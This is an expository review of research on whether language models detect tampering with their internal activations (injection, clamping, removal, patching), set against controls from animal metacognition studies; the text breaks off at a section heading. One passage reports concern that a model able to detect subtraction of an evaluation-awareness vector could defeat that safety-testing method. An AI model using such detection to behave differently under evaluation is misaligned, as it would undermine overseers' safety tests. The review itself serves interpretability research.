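# Testing whether language models can detect tampering with their own internal states

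## Internal states, how they are altered, and what counts as noticing

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for each possible next piece of text, based on the text so far. This computation produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which users never see. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments in which they change some of these activations during the computation and ask the model whether it notices anything. The results bear on whether a model's statements about itself carry information about its internal processes, and on whether it could detect tampering. Researchers disagree about how to interpret them. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, a review for the research group Eleos AI, calls the current results "fairly messy".

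Most of this work builds on one experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude Opus 4.1 that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On a control trial, he changed nothing, and the model began its reply by denying that it detected an injected thought. On an injected trial, he used the same prompt but added a pattern representing text in capital letters to the model's activations while it processed the prompt. The model began its reply by reporting what appeared to be an injected thought, then connected it with loudness or shouting, although the prompt mentions neither capitals nor shouting.

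Lindsey picked this example because it is striking, and even his best models failed on most injected trials. The model in the example achieves both detection, which means reporting that someone has altered something, and identification, which means correctly naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect an alteration while naming the wrong concept. Neither term implies that the model experiences anything, a question Lindsey leaves aside.

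### What the model computes

Claude, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so each token position has one running vector that continues through the whole stack. This vector is called the residual stream.

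A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information already at the current position. If the residual stream enters a layer as h, it leaves as h + a + m, where a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. Because layers only add to the stream, a pattern that an experimenter adds at one layer stays available to later layers unless one of them adds the opposite pattern.

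A change made only while the model reads the question can also affect the answer many tokens later, because attention uses quantities that the model computed at earlier positions and stored in a cache. In the capitals example, however, Lindsey injected continuously from the blank line before the question to the end of the reply.

The model converts the vector from its last layer into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software divides the logits by a setting called temperature, turns the results into probabilities, and uses these to draw the next token at random. A low temperature makes the most likely token nearly certain to be drawn, and a high one evens out the odds. Logits can reveal an effect that doesn't appear in the text. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that an injection moved an open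 model's logits very slightly towards "yes", even though the model almost always answered "no".

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions in a consistent character, and affects how readily it discusses its own workings. The base models Lindsey tested did not distinguish injected trials from control trials, so whatever produces the behaviour in Claude either arises in post-training or needs post-training to bring it out.

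### Concepts as directions

A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a concept can correspond to a direction in that space. This is because layers read the residual stream by taking weighted sums of its entries, which measures how far the vector extends along particular directions. Later layers can easily use information represented as directions, and training tends to produce such representations. The space also contains far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so many concepts can coexist with little interference.

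To find the direction for capitals, Lindsey recorded the activations that a prompt in capital letters produced and subtracted the activations that a control prompt produced. The subtraction removes most of what the two prompts share, such as the format of the conversation, and leaves a concept vector. Lindsey acknowledges that the vector may also carry meanings for the model that the experimenter did not intend.

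Sparse autoencoders find directions without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives this sum as x ≈ x₀ + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where x₀ is a constant, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. On any given text, fᵢ(x) is zero for most features.

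### Four ways to alter an activation

The simplest alteration is to add a vector. The experimenter picks a layer and some token positions and replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is the concept vector and α is the strength. This is called injection in most of the experiments. The added vector does not depend on the text the model is reading, so a strength that keeps the output coherent for one text may make it incoherent for another.

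Clamping holds one feature of a sparse autoencoder at a fixed value c. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes clamping a feature high to increase its influence or low to dampen it. In the version that *AxBench* (2025) tests, the experimenter also adds back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Only the clamped feature's contribution then changes, and the activation h becomes h + (c − f)d, where f is the feature's strength before clamping and d is its direction. Clamping is therefore an addition whose size depends on the input. If the text already activates the feature at strength c, clamping changes nothing, and the model has nothing to detect. If the experimenter doesn't add back the unreconstructed part, the activation loses it, which is a second, unintended change.

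An experimenter can also remove a direction from an activation h. For a vector v of length one, h − (h·v)v has no component along v at that position, though a later layer may add one back. A cruder method subtracts a fixed multiple of v, which can overshoot and push the activation the opposite way. Subtraction is already used outside introspection research. A LessWrong commenter on *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* noted that Anthropic had subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness when it tested the safety of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and worried that the method would stop working on models that can detect the subtraction. Removal is better for testing whether a model detects a change than whether it can identify the change, since no foreign concept has been added for the model to name.

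Finally, in a technique called patching, the experimenter saves the activations at some layer and position while the model processes one text, then writes them over the corresponding activations while it processes another. The model computed these replacement activations itself, though for a different text, whereas an added vector can push the residual stream to values that no text would produce. Lindsey describes earlier studies that patched activations into a prompt asking for a summary, so that the model put their meaning into words. He does not count this as introspection because the model explains the activations without showing any sign of recognizing them as foreign.

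### Why asking is not enough

Asking a language model what is going on inside it, without altering the network, can produce a false account. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of the creative process behind it. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. The likeliest explanation is imitation. The training data includes many human accounts of how it feels to think, write and change one's mind, and a model that has learned to continue such text can fluently describe an inner process whether or not it took place.

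A fluent account of a model's internal state is not evidence that the account is accurate, and in an ordinary conversation there is little to check it against. When a model writes about elephants, nobody knows independently what it was "thinking". But when experimenters deliberately alter the state, they know which concept they inserted, at which layer and tokens, and that they inserted nothing on control trials. If the model's reports change with the alteration while the prompt text stays the same, the alteration caused the change.

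That check covers only part of a reply. In the capitals example, Claude also described the injected thought as overly intense and standing out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that these details may be embellishment prompted by the wording of the question, since he can verify only that an injection took place and what it was about. Injected vectors also never occur in training or normal use, so success in the experiment does not establish that a model can report states that arise on their own.

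### What a report must satisfy

The reports could still change for uninteresting reasons, and Lindsey requires a model's description of its internal state to meet four conditions before he calls it introspective awareness.

The description must be accurate. Models fail this requirement when they claim knowledge they lack or wrongly describe how they did a calculation.

The description must also be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes. If the state had been different, the description would have been different too. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate but doesn't meet this requirement, because it would be repeating what it learned in training without inspecting anything. Injection tests grounding directly, since the experimenter changes the state and checks whether the description changes with it.

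Internality requires that the influence run inside the network and not through the text the model has already written. One of Lindsey's trials fails this requirement. Lindsey injected a vector for amphitheatres at a late layer, and the model first denied any injected thought, described its mental state as like its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injection about amphitheatres. Someone reading only its output could have drawn the same conclusion. Lindsey therefore counts a success only if the model reports the injection before it mentions the concept, as it did with the capitals.

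His fourth condition, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", the usual way to answer, and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The answer is accurate and grounded, and the influence is internal. But the model registered nothing about its own state before the final word; it only completed the sentence with a word it was already inclined to say. Lindsey requires the model to first represent the fact that it has a thought about love, and the report to derive from that representation.

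He did not test this condition directly, and his indirect evidence rests on how he phrased the question. A model asked whether it detects an injected thought cannot answer just by naming the concept, because "capitals" does not answer a yes-or-no question. To get from the injected pattern to "yes", it needs some further step, such as registering that the pattern does not fit the context. This inference is reasonable, but an injected vector might also raise the probability of "yes" without the model registering anything. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test must rule out every explanation based on the task alone, and that the evidence so far does not do this.

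Other researchers use different criteria. Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state through a causal process that links the state to the report. The elephant story does not meet this "lightweight" definition, but another of their cases does, in which Gemini, running at a low temperature, judged from the evenness of its own replies that its temperature was probably low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like a patient learning of a fever by reading the thermometer. They repeated the temperature experiment with four newer models and found that the style of the requested text largely determined the answer. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence nearly always called their temperature high, whatever it was. Models also judged their own temperature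 no better than other models did from the same text.

Song and colleagues propose instead that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same or less computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. This definition requires privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates with hunger, since people can tell they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. Lindsey prefers this definition to the lightweight one, and it explains much of the appeal of his experiment. An observer who sees only the prompt cannot tell injected trials from control trials, because the prompt is identical in both. An observer who could see the activations and also knew the concept vector could find the injection with a single dot product, using far less computation than the model does. Only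 the clause about special knowledge excludes that observer from the comparison.

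## How animal experiments separate self-monitoring from learned shortcuts

Since the mid-1990s, psychologists have studied whether animals have metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own cognitive processes. An animal can't say whether it is sure of an answer, so researchers give it another way to show this, such as declining a test. Researchers can ask a language model directly, but its answer may only imitate human text. In both cases, they need to find out what produced the behaviour that looks like self-monitoring.

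Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, distinguishes private mechanisms, which involve privileged access, from public ones, which do not. A psychologist asked for the title of B. F. Skinner's first book has to search her own memory, which nobody else can do for her. If a friend asks whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, she can say yes because she knows her own expertise and what six-year-olds tend to ask, but the friend could judge that about as well. Hampton argues that, because animals give no verbal reports, researchers can infer a private mechanism only by excluding the likely public ones, and he doubts that his list of alternatives is complete.

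### Declining difficult trials

Smith and colleagues published the first experiment of this kind in 1995, with a single bottlenose dolphin. The dolphin heard a tone and had to choose one paddle if the frequency was 2,100 hertz and another if it was between 1,200 and 2,099 hertz. It made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2,100 hertz. The researchers then added a third paddle that let the dolphin skip the tone and get an easy one of 1,200 hertz instead. The dolphin seldom used this paddle after low tones and used it more often as the tones neared 2,100 hertz. Human volunteers with a similar escape option behaved almost identically.

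The dolphin may have known when it was unsure, or it may just have learned to choose the third paddle for tones near 2,100 hertz, which were also the difficult ones. It could have learned this by tracking how often each paddle led to a reward after each tone and picking the one with the best record. After a tone of 1,300 hertz, the right paddle nearly always earns a reward. Just below 2,100 hertz, the left and right paddles both have poor records, while the third paddle leads to an easy tone and usually a reward. The dolphin would therefore choose the third paddle in the range where it makes mistakes, without needing to register that it is uncertain. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, list Le Pelley, Crystal and Foote, and Smith's own group among the researchers who examined explanations based on association and reward.

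Hampton suggests checking this by moving the whole task to new frequencies, with 3,100 hertz as the standard and lower tones from 2,200 hertz up. A dolphin that responds to its own uncertainty should immediately start declining tones near the new boundary, whereas one that has learned to decline particular tones would have to learn again.

He also sees two shortcuts that do not depend on the tone. The first is that the dolphin wavered on difficult trials and could have learned to choose the third paddle whenever it wavered. It would then be using information about itself, but anyone watching could use the same information. Wavering itself is not evidence of self-monitoring, since an animal with no ready response will be slow whether or not it knows why. The second shortcut is response competition. All three paddles were available at once, and on easy trials a strong inclination towards the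 left or right paddle would make any other response unlikely. On difficult trials that inclination is weak, so the dolphin would choose the third paddle more often even if it had learned nothing about difficulty.

In 1998 Smith and colleagues removed the cue in the stimulus by testing memory. Two monkeys saw four random polygons in a row, then a single polygon, and had to indicate whether it had been in the list. They remembered the first and last polygons better than the middle ones, as people do with lists, and they declined more tests of the middle ones. They could not have used a polygon's appearance to decide which tests to decline, because the experimenters assigned 101 polygons to the list positions at random. But they could still have used hesitation or response competition as cues. One monkey, Baker, also declined many tests of polygons that had not been in the list, although he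 usually got those right. Hampton proposes checking whether Baker was slow on those trials, which would suggest that he was relying on his response time rather than his memory.

### Choosing before the test appears

Hampton's 2001 experiment separated the decision to take a test from the test itself. Rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out of a set. Hampton lengthened the delay until their scores fell between chance and perfect. At the end of the delay, before the test pictures appeared, the monkey could accept the test and get a favourite food for a correct answer, or decline it and get a less attractive food for certain. On forced trials, it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they accepted than on the forced ones.

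Forced trials measure how well the monkey does when it can't decline the test. Suppose it remembers the picture on 60% of trials and guesses on the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right. On forced trials it will score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. If it declines tests at random, it will also score 70% on the ones it accepts. If it declines whenever it has forgotten the picture, it will score 100% on the ones it accepts. A gap between accepted and forced accuracy therefore shows that declining is related to whether the monkey would have answered correctly, but not what the monkey used to decide. A monkey that declined every test after a long delay would also produce a gap, since long delays make the test harder.

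Hampton therefore showed the monkeys new pictures every day so that they could not learn which ones were hard. They declined more often when he lengthened the delay. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of information seeking in an arctic fox that reviews this work, they stayed accurate at long delays when they had the option to decline. On some trials Hampton showed no picture at the start, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they declined the great majority of those tests.

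In these no-sample trials, as in injection experiments, the experimenter sets the internal state and does not have to guess it. The trials are useful because the monkeys extended a response they had learned in other circumstances to a new situation. They are not conclusive by themselves, because anyone watching the screen could also have predicted that the monkey would fail.

Because the monkey chooses before the test appears, response competition can't explain its choice, and wavering between options it hasn't seen is an unlikely cue. Hampton allows for one exception, that a monkey might recognize from its posture or level of arousal that it has been inattentive. This could explain the no-sample trials only if the picture itself made the monkey attentive. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, a study of artificial neural networks, mentions another proposal, that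 monkeys decline the test when a picture looks complicated or hard to remember. That would not explain why they declined more often after longer delays.

Having animals choose whether to take a test before it begins doesn't rule out learned shortcuts without the other controls. Foote and Crystal had rats make this choice before a test about lengths of time but never tried new lengths, so the rats may have learned which ones to avoid. In an experiment by Suda-King, orangutans chose before the final test but could already see what it would contain. Two studies that used an early choice with pigeons found no sign of metacognition, so the design does not always produce a positive result.

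### Betting after the answer

In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006), rhesus monkeys bet on answers they had already given. In the memory version, a monkey saw six pictures, then nine at once, and had to touch the one that had been among the six. Before learning whether it was right, it chose between two bets. The high bet won three tokens for a correct answer and lost three for a wrong one, while the low bet always won one token. The monkeys could exchange tokens for food.

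If an answer has probability p of being right, the high bet wins 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens on average. That is more than the one certain token only if p is above two-thirds. To earn the most, the monkey therefore has to tell which of its answers are likely to be right. The monkeys made the high bet more often after correct answers than after wrong ones.

The monkey bet after answering, so the two responses did not compete. But by then it had experienced answering, including how long it took. Kornell and colleagues found that monkeys tended to take longer on answers that were wrong and on answers they then bet low on, so a monkey could have based its bet on how quickly it had answered.

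The monkeys had learned to bet on perceptual tests and continued to bet sensibly when they moved to the memory test. This transfer is good evidence that they had not just learned to link particular stimuli with particular bets. It is weaker evidence that they were not basing their bets on how long they took to answer, because slow answers are probably more often wrong in both tasks. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error.

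Work with rats suggests a way to test the response-time explanation. After a choice, a rat can wait for a possible reward or give up, and it tends to wait longer when its choice was right. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that waiting time tracked accuracy much more closely than reaction time did. Waiting based only on reaction time could not have tracked accuracy more closely than reaction time itself, so the rats must have used something else, though this could still be another cue in their behaviour.

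### Limiting what the animal can learn

In most of these experiments the animal gets a reward or a penalty after every trial, so it can easily learn which responses are rewarded for which stimuli. Some researchers therefore defer the feedback. Subias and colleagues describe experiments in which the animal received all its rewards and penalties together after several trials. This made it hard to connect a particular penalty with a particular stimulus, so if the animal still declined the difficult trials, it was less likely to be doing so because it had been rewarded for declining those stimuli. Deferral can't undo what the animal has already learned from immediate feedback, so it works best when combined with new stimuli or a new task.

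Other experiments use behaviour that needs little training. Call and Carpenter hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the subject and sometimes not. Children, chimpanzees and orangutans could bend down and look through the tubes before choosing, and they looked more often when they had not seen where the food went. Rhesus monkeys later did the same. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* tested 120 monkeys on a single decision each. The monkeys tended to go to the correct location if they had watched a person hide the food, and to a place from which they could check both possible locations if their view had been blocked. Because each monkey made only one decision, it could not learn a rule from a series of rewards during the test.

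Response competition could still explain why animals look into tubes, since an animal that knows where the food is may grab it before doing anything else. If so, a better reward should strengthen the urge to grab and reduce looking. Subias and colleagues report that neither apes nor macaques showed this pattern. In one experiment, apes looked more often when the reward was better, even when they already knew where it was. That counts against response competition, although the apes may simply have enjoyed looking at the food.

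### What remains in dispute

Researchers now mostly agree that simple association does not explain all of these results. According to Subias and colleagues, the field now accepts some form of metacognition in great apes and several kinds of macaque, while the evidence for capuchin monkeys remains unclear. Hampton has also become more confident in introspection as an explanation. In 2009 he considered it the most likely explanation of his own experiment but thought public mechanisms could account for most of the others. Hampton (2019) concludes that some metacognition in monkeys appears to rest on introspection of private mental states.

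Newer experiments have extended the range of memories that monkeys seem to monitor. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five images in a row and then asked which of two had come first. When the two images had appeared close together in the sequence, the monkeys made more mistakes and declined more tests. The images themselves didn't indicate how far apart they had appeared, so the monkeys were probably not using the stimulus as a cue. But the option to decline appeared at the same time as the test, so response competition could again explain why they declined.

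The main disagreement is now about what kind of internal process makes an animal decline a test. Carruthers argues that an animal could decline because it judges the test risky or because the situation makes it anxious. Either would be a first-order process, meaning one about the task or the world. A second-order process is about another process in the same system, such as a judgement that one's own memory is weak. Perner describes the difficulty as distinguishing being in a state from knowing that one is in it. An animal's uncertainty may make it decline without the animal representing itself as uncertain. Lindsey's fourth condition, metacognitive representation, raises much the same difficulty for language models.

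Controls for stimuli and rewards do not settle whether an animal is monitoring itself, because anxiety would also carry over to new tasks and could also arise before a test appears. But Subias and colleagues point out that people may rely on external cues when judging their own knowledge, so using a cue does not automatically rule out metacognition. Wavering is hard to classify because the movement is visible to others but felt only by the animal. According to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, studies of humans have found that such behaviour contributes to people's reports of confidence, which researchers normally count as metacognitive.

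### Reporting stimulation of the brain

The experiments described so far change what the animal sees or hears. Afraz and his colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health came closer to an injection experiment by changing brain activity directly. They used optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light so that light pulses can activate them. In *Behavioral detection of optogenetic stimulation in inferior temporal cortex* (Azadi, Bohn and colleagues, 2022), they trained macaques to detect and report pulses to an area involved in recognizing objects.

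The monkeys learned to do this, but their success depended heavily on the image they were viewing, and they found the pulses hardest to detect when the screen was blank. Lafer-Sousa, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral detectability of optogenetic stimulation of inferior temporal cortex*, found that the size of the object on the screen also affected detection. In the published version of their study, Azadi, Bohn and colleagues (2023) conclude that stimulation distorts what the monkey is currently seeing in ways it can easily detect.

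Monkeys that report stimulation of their visual cortex may be reporting a change in the apparent image and not a change in their brains. Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024) provide more evidence for this reading in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*. They stimulated about a cubic millimetre of cortex on half of the trials, and also briefly altered the image on the screen. A machine-learning system used the monkeys' responses to search for alterations that looked to them like stimulation. This method makes sense only if stimulation changes what the monkey sees in a way that an altered image can imitate. A monkey that reports stimulation this way has detected an internal change, but may not know that the change is internal.

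Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Detection of Optogenetic Stimulation in Somatosensory Cortex by Non-Human Primates*, researchers used light to stimulate the part of the cortex that handles touch on the hand in two macaques. Before the detection task, the stimulation made the monkeys bring the hand to the face to examine it, rub their fingers or shake the hand. They seem to have felt a touch and looked for its cause on the skin.

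A failure to report stimulation is also hard to interpret. In a later conference abstract, *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?*, the Afraz group considers two reasons why stimulation is hard to detect without an image. The surrounding circuit may suppress the added activity, leaving little change to detect. Or the neurons may respond to the light as usual, but the monkey cannot detect the change because the image is missing. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by recording from the neurons, but not from the monkey's behaviour alone. The same ambiguity arises when a language model misses an injection, since later layers may have cancelled the added vector.

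Detection experiments also need control trials. In *Multi-area recordings and optogenetics in the awake, behaving marmoset*, 40% of trials had neither stimulation nor a visual target, and the marmoset earned a reward on these trials by keeping its eyes still. This discouraged it from reporting something on every trial. The researchers paired stimulation with a random half of the visual targets and delivered it without a target on some other trials, so they could compare reports of the target alone, the stimulation alone and both together.

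An animal could also detect the light through a flash, heat or some effect of the equipment. *Long-term all-optical interrogation of cortical neurons in awake-behaving nonhuman primates* therefore included trials with the laser aimed at nearby cortex that had not been made sensitive to light. An animal that responds to the equipment should report those pulses too. For the same reason, *Optogenetic activation of visual thalamus generates artificial visual percepts* compared three tree shrews that had implants in the visual thalamus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, with two that had implants in other brain areas.

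### Changing confidence without changing performance

Researchers can also silence part of the brain and see what the animal loses. If one process produces both the answer and the animal's confidence in it, disrupting that process should affect both. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, researchers suppressed an area that processes visual motion while monkeys judged which way a field of dots was moving. This temporarily biased both the monkeys' judgements and their confidence, which they showed by taking or declining a sure bet. A first-order process could explain that result, because both could depend on the same altered evidence about motion. A change in confidence without a change in performance is more informative.

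In 2013, Komura and colleagues studied the monkey pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain that is connected to the visual cortex. According to *Cerebral hierarchies*, about 30% of the neurons there fired faster when monkeys behaved as if they were certain, regardless of what they had perceived. The monkeys could opt out of a trial for a smaller reward, and they were more likely to do so when these neurons fired weakly, even if the stimulus was equally clear. After the researchers silenced these neurons with a drug, the monkeys opted out more often but performed just as well on the task. Because the drug changed the monkeys' brains and not the stimuli, the stimuli cannot explain the increase in opting out.

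Lower confidence is the natural explanation for the additional opt-outs, but some may have come from a bias in choosing between options. In *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit*, researchers silenced the pulvinar on one side of the brain in two macaques. The animals became less inclined to choose targets on the opposite side, while their ability to tell colours apart hardly changed.

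Studies of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, provide further evidence. In a radio report for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Hirshon describes how Miyashita's group at the University of Tokyo scanned macaques during tests of metamemory, the ability to judge one's own memory. The group found one prefrontal area for older memories and another for recent ones. Scans show only which areas are active, but Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, describe two studies in which other researchers temporarily silenced prefrontal areas in monkeys that bet on their answers. One area mattered for judging memories of familiar objects, and another for recognizing that an object was unfamiliar. Kwok and colleagues studied monkeys with permanent damage and found that introspection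 about memory depended on the upper part of the side of the prefrontal cortex, but not on the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. Subias and colleagues conclude from several studies of this region that monkeys with damage there can know something and behave as if they did not.

These results are harder to explain by a shortcut in the stimulus or by general impairment. They suggest that judging an answer involves some computation beyond producing it, but they don't show that the animal represents itself as knowing or not knowing. *Knowing Ourselves Together*, which argues that human metacognition has cultural origins, accepts that prefrontal inactivation in rodents and monkeys points to a second-order computation. But such a computation could run automatically. Reward learning and second-order processing are also compatible on this view, because an animal could learn through ordinary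 reward to use a signal about its own state.

### The same controls for language models

Ackerman (2025) adapted the opt-out design to language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. The other controls can be adapted too, including for experiments that alter activations. The table lists the question each control raises.

| Control in animal experiments | Explanation it tests | Question for a test on a language model |
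|---|---|---|
| New stimuli or a new kind of task | The animal learned responses to particular stimuli | Does the model still detect alterations with new concepts, prompts and layers? |
| Choice before the test appears | The animal reads its own hesitation | Does the model report the alteration before its own text gives any clue? |
| Choice separate from the answer, or rewards of different value | The animal declines because no other response is strong | Does the alteration merely weaken the model's usual "no"? |
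| Comparison of accepted and forced tests | The animal declines at random | Is the model more accurate on trials it accepts than on trials it must answer? |
| Trials with no sample to remember | The animal follows a habit unrelated to its memory | Does the report change when only the internal state changes? |
| Deferred feedback, or one decision per animal | Rewards during the test taught the response | Did training reward the model for reports like these? |
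| Trials without stimulation | The animal tends to report something on every trial | How often does the model report an alteration on control trials? |
| Light aimed at untreated cortex | The animal notices the equipment | Does a meaningless vector of the same strength produce the same report? |
| Different images during stimulation | The animal notices a change in what it sees | Can the model tell an altered activation from unusual text in the prompt? |
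| Silencing a brain area | One process produces both the answer and the confidence | Can researchers disable a component and impair detection but not the model's other abilities? |

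## Choosing and inserting the alteration

Researchers running an injection experiment choose which vector to add, at which layer and tokens, and how strongly. Any of these choices can determine whether the model detects the injection.

### Extracting the vector

Lindsey found the direction for capitals with a pair of contrasting prompts. A pair lets the experimenter decide exactly what the contrast is. But pairs are hard to produce in a uniform way, because models may represent different concepts, at different tokens, in response to the same prompt. For his systematic tests, Lindsey therefore used a recipe that works for any word. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}", recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the mean of the same recording over 100 other words:

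v = h(word) − mean of h(other words)

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took each vector from the same version of the model they injected it into, since training can change what a vector represents.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used the word recipe for concrete nouns and sets of sentences for more abstract concepts. For betrayal, it averaged the activations over 20 sentences such as "He betrayed my trust" and subtracted the average over 20 sentences such as "He respected my trust". Averaging over many sentences makes the vector depend less on incidental wording than it would with a single pair.

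### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream had only three entries. For "Tell me about bread", the model computes (4, 3, 1), and the mean over other words is (2, 2, −1). The concept vector is the difference, v = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. Later, while the model reads the detection question, the stream at one token is h = (2, 4, −4), which has length 6. Injection at strength α = 2 gives

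h' = h + αv = (2, 4, −4) + 2 × (2, 1, 2) = (6, 6, 0).

Clamping a feature with direction d from its present value a to a target value c gives

h' = h + (c − a)d.

Let d be v scaled to length one, (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), and let a be how far h extends along d. A real sparse autoencoder calculates a with learned weights, so its value can differ from this one. With a target of c = 6, the two methods compare as follows.

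| Text at the token | h | a | After injection, α = 2 | After clamping, c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to bread | (2, 4, −4) | 0 | (6, 6, 0) | (6, 6, 0) |
| Somewhat related | (4, 5, −2) | 3 | (8, 7, 2) | (6, 6, 0) |
| Strongly related | (6, 6, 0) | 6 | (10, 8, 4) | (6, 6, 0), unchanged |

If the text is already about bread, injection pushes the bread feature above its target value, while clamping sets it to exactly that value. If the experimenter takes the target from ordinary text, the feature stays within its natural range, although it may still be out of place in the context.

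Despite this advantage, hardly any detection tests use clamped features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses clamping to change what a model writes, not to test whether the model notices. Macar and colleagues apply the same formula to MLP features, but only to identify which features matter after an ordinary injection.

The closest test is by Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained a small Gemma model to report whether a particular feature was active at a particular token. They then switched the feature on, at its median natural value, or off, at zero, and checked whether the report changed to match. After ordinary training, the model reported natural values well but often did no better than chance on values the researchers had set. Because this model was trained for the task and asked about one named feature,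 the result does not show whether an ordinary model would notice that someone had clamped part of its internal state.

### Units of strength

The strength of the injection in the example depends on how a paper measures it. Lindsey multiplies the vector as extracted, as do Macar and colleagues, so both would call the strength 2. Hahami and colleagues first scale the vector to length one, so they would call it 6. Two other papers measure strength relative to the activations already there. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) uses the typical length of an activation at that layer, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the activation being altered. Both would give a strength of about 1, because the added vector is as long as h.

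Injection strengths from different papers cannot be compared without conversion. Even within one study, the same number can be too weak for one model and suitable for another. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected vectors into layers 26 to 53 of two 80-layer models, at strength 2.5 in Llama 70B and 10 in Qwen 72B. Relative units help, but Rubin and colleagues caution that vectors of the same relative size may not disrupt two networks equally.

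### Choosing the layer

Injecting the vector at an early layer gives the model more layers to process it, but also more layers to cancel it. A late injection is closer to the output and more likely to affect the model's words directly. The best layer depends on the model and on what the experimenter asks it to report.

| Study | Model | What the model has to report | Best layer found | Strength there |
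|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | That there is an injection, and its concept | About two-thirds of the way through | 2 or 4 times the extracted vector |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | The same | 37 of 62 | 4 times the extracted vector |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Which of ten sentences | 2 of 32 | 5 times a vector of length one |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Which of ten tokens, or none | 3 of 36 | 3 times the activation's length |
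| Zou and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | The same | 0 of 48 | 5 times the activation's length |
| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B, base model | Which of nine sentences | 0 of 64 | 4 times the typical activation's length |

The layers in the first two rows are a compromise between detecting the injection and identifying the concept. Gemma detected injections best in the middle layers. When the researchers wrote "Yes, I detect an injected thought" into its reply, it named the concept more accurately as the injections moved towards the late layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar gap in Qwen3 235B, which detected most injections at layer 30 but named the most concepts correctly at layer 70. When Lindsey injected into very late layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection.

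All of these researchers take the vector from the same layer where they inject it. As Lindsey notes, a layer may therefore give good results because it represents the concept clearly, not because the model is good at processing alterations there.

Models locate injections best when these are made in the first few layers, probably because the model needs the remaining layers to carry the information to the position where it answers. But at layer 0 the residual stream contains little beyond the word itself, so injecting there is close to changing the input. The choice of layer can also change a study's conclusion. At the same relative strength, Rubin and colleagues' model located 37.7% of injections at layer 6 and 89.6% at layer 0, so testing only layer 6 would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

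### Choosing the strength

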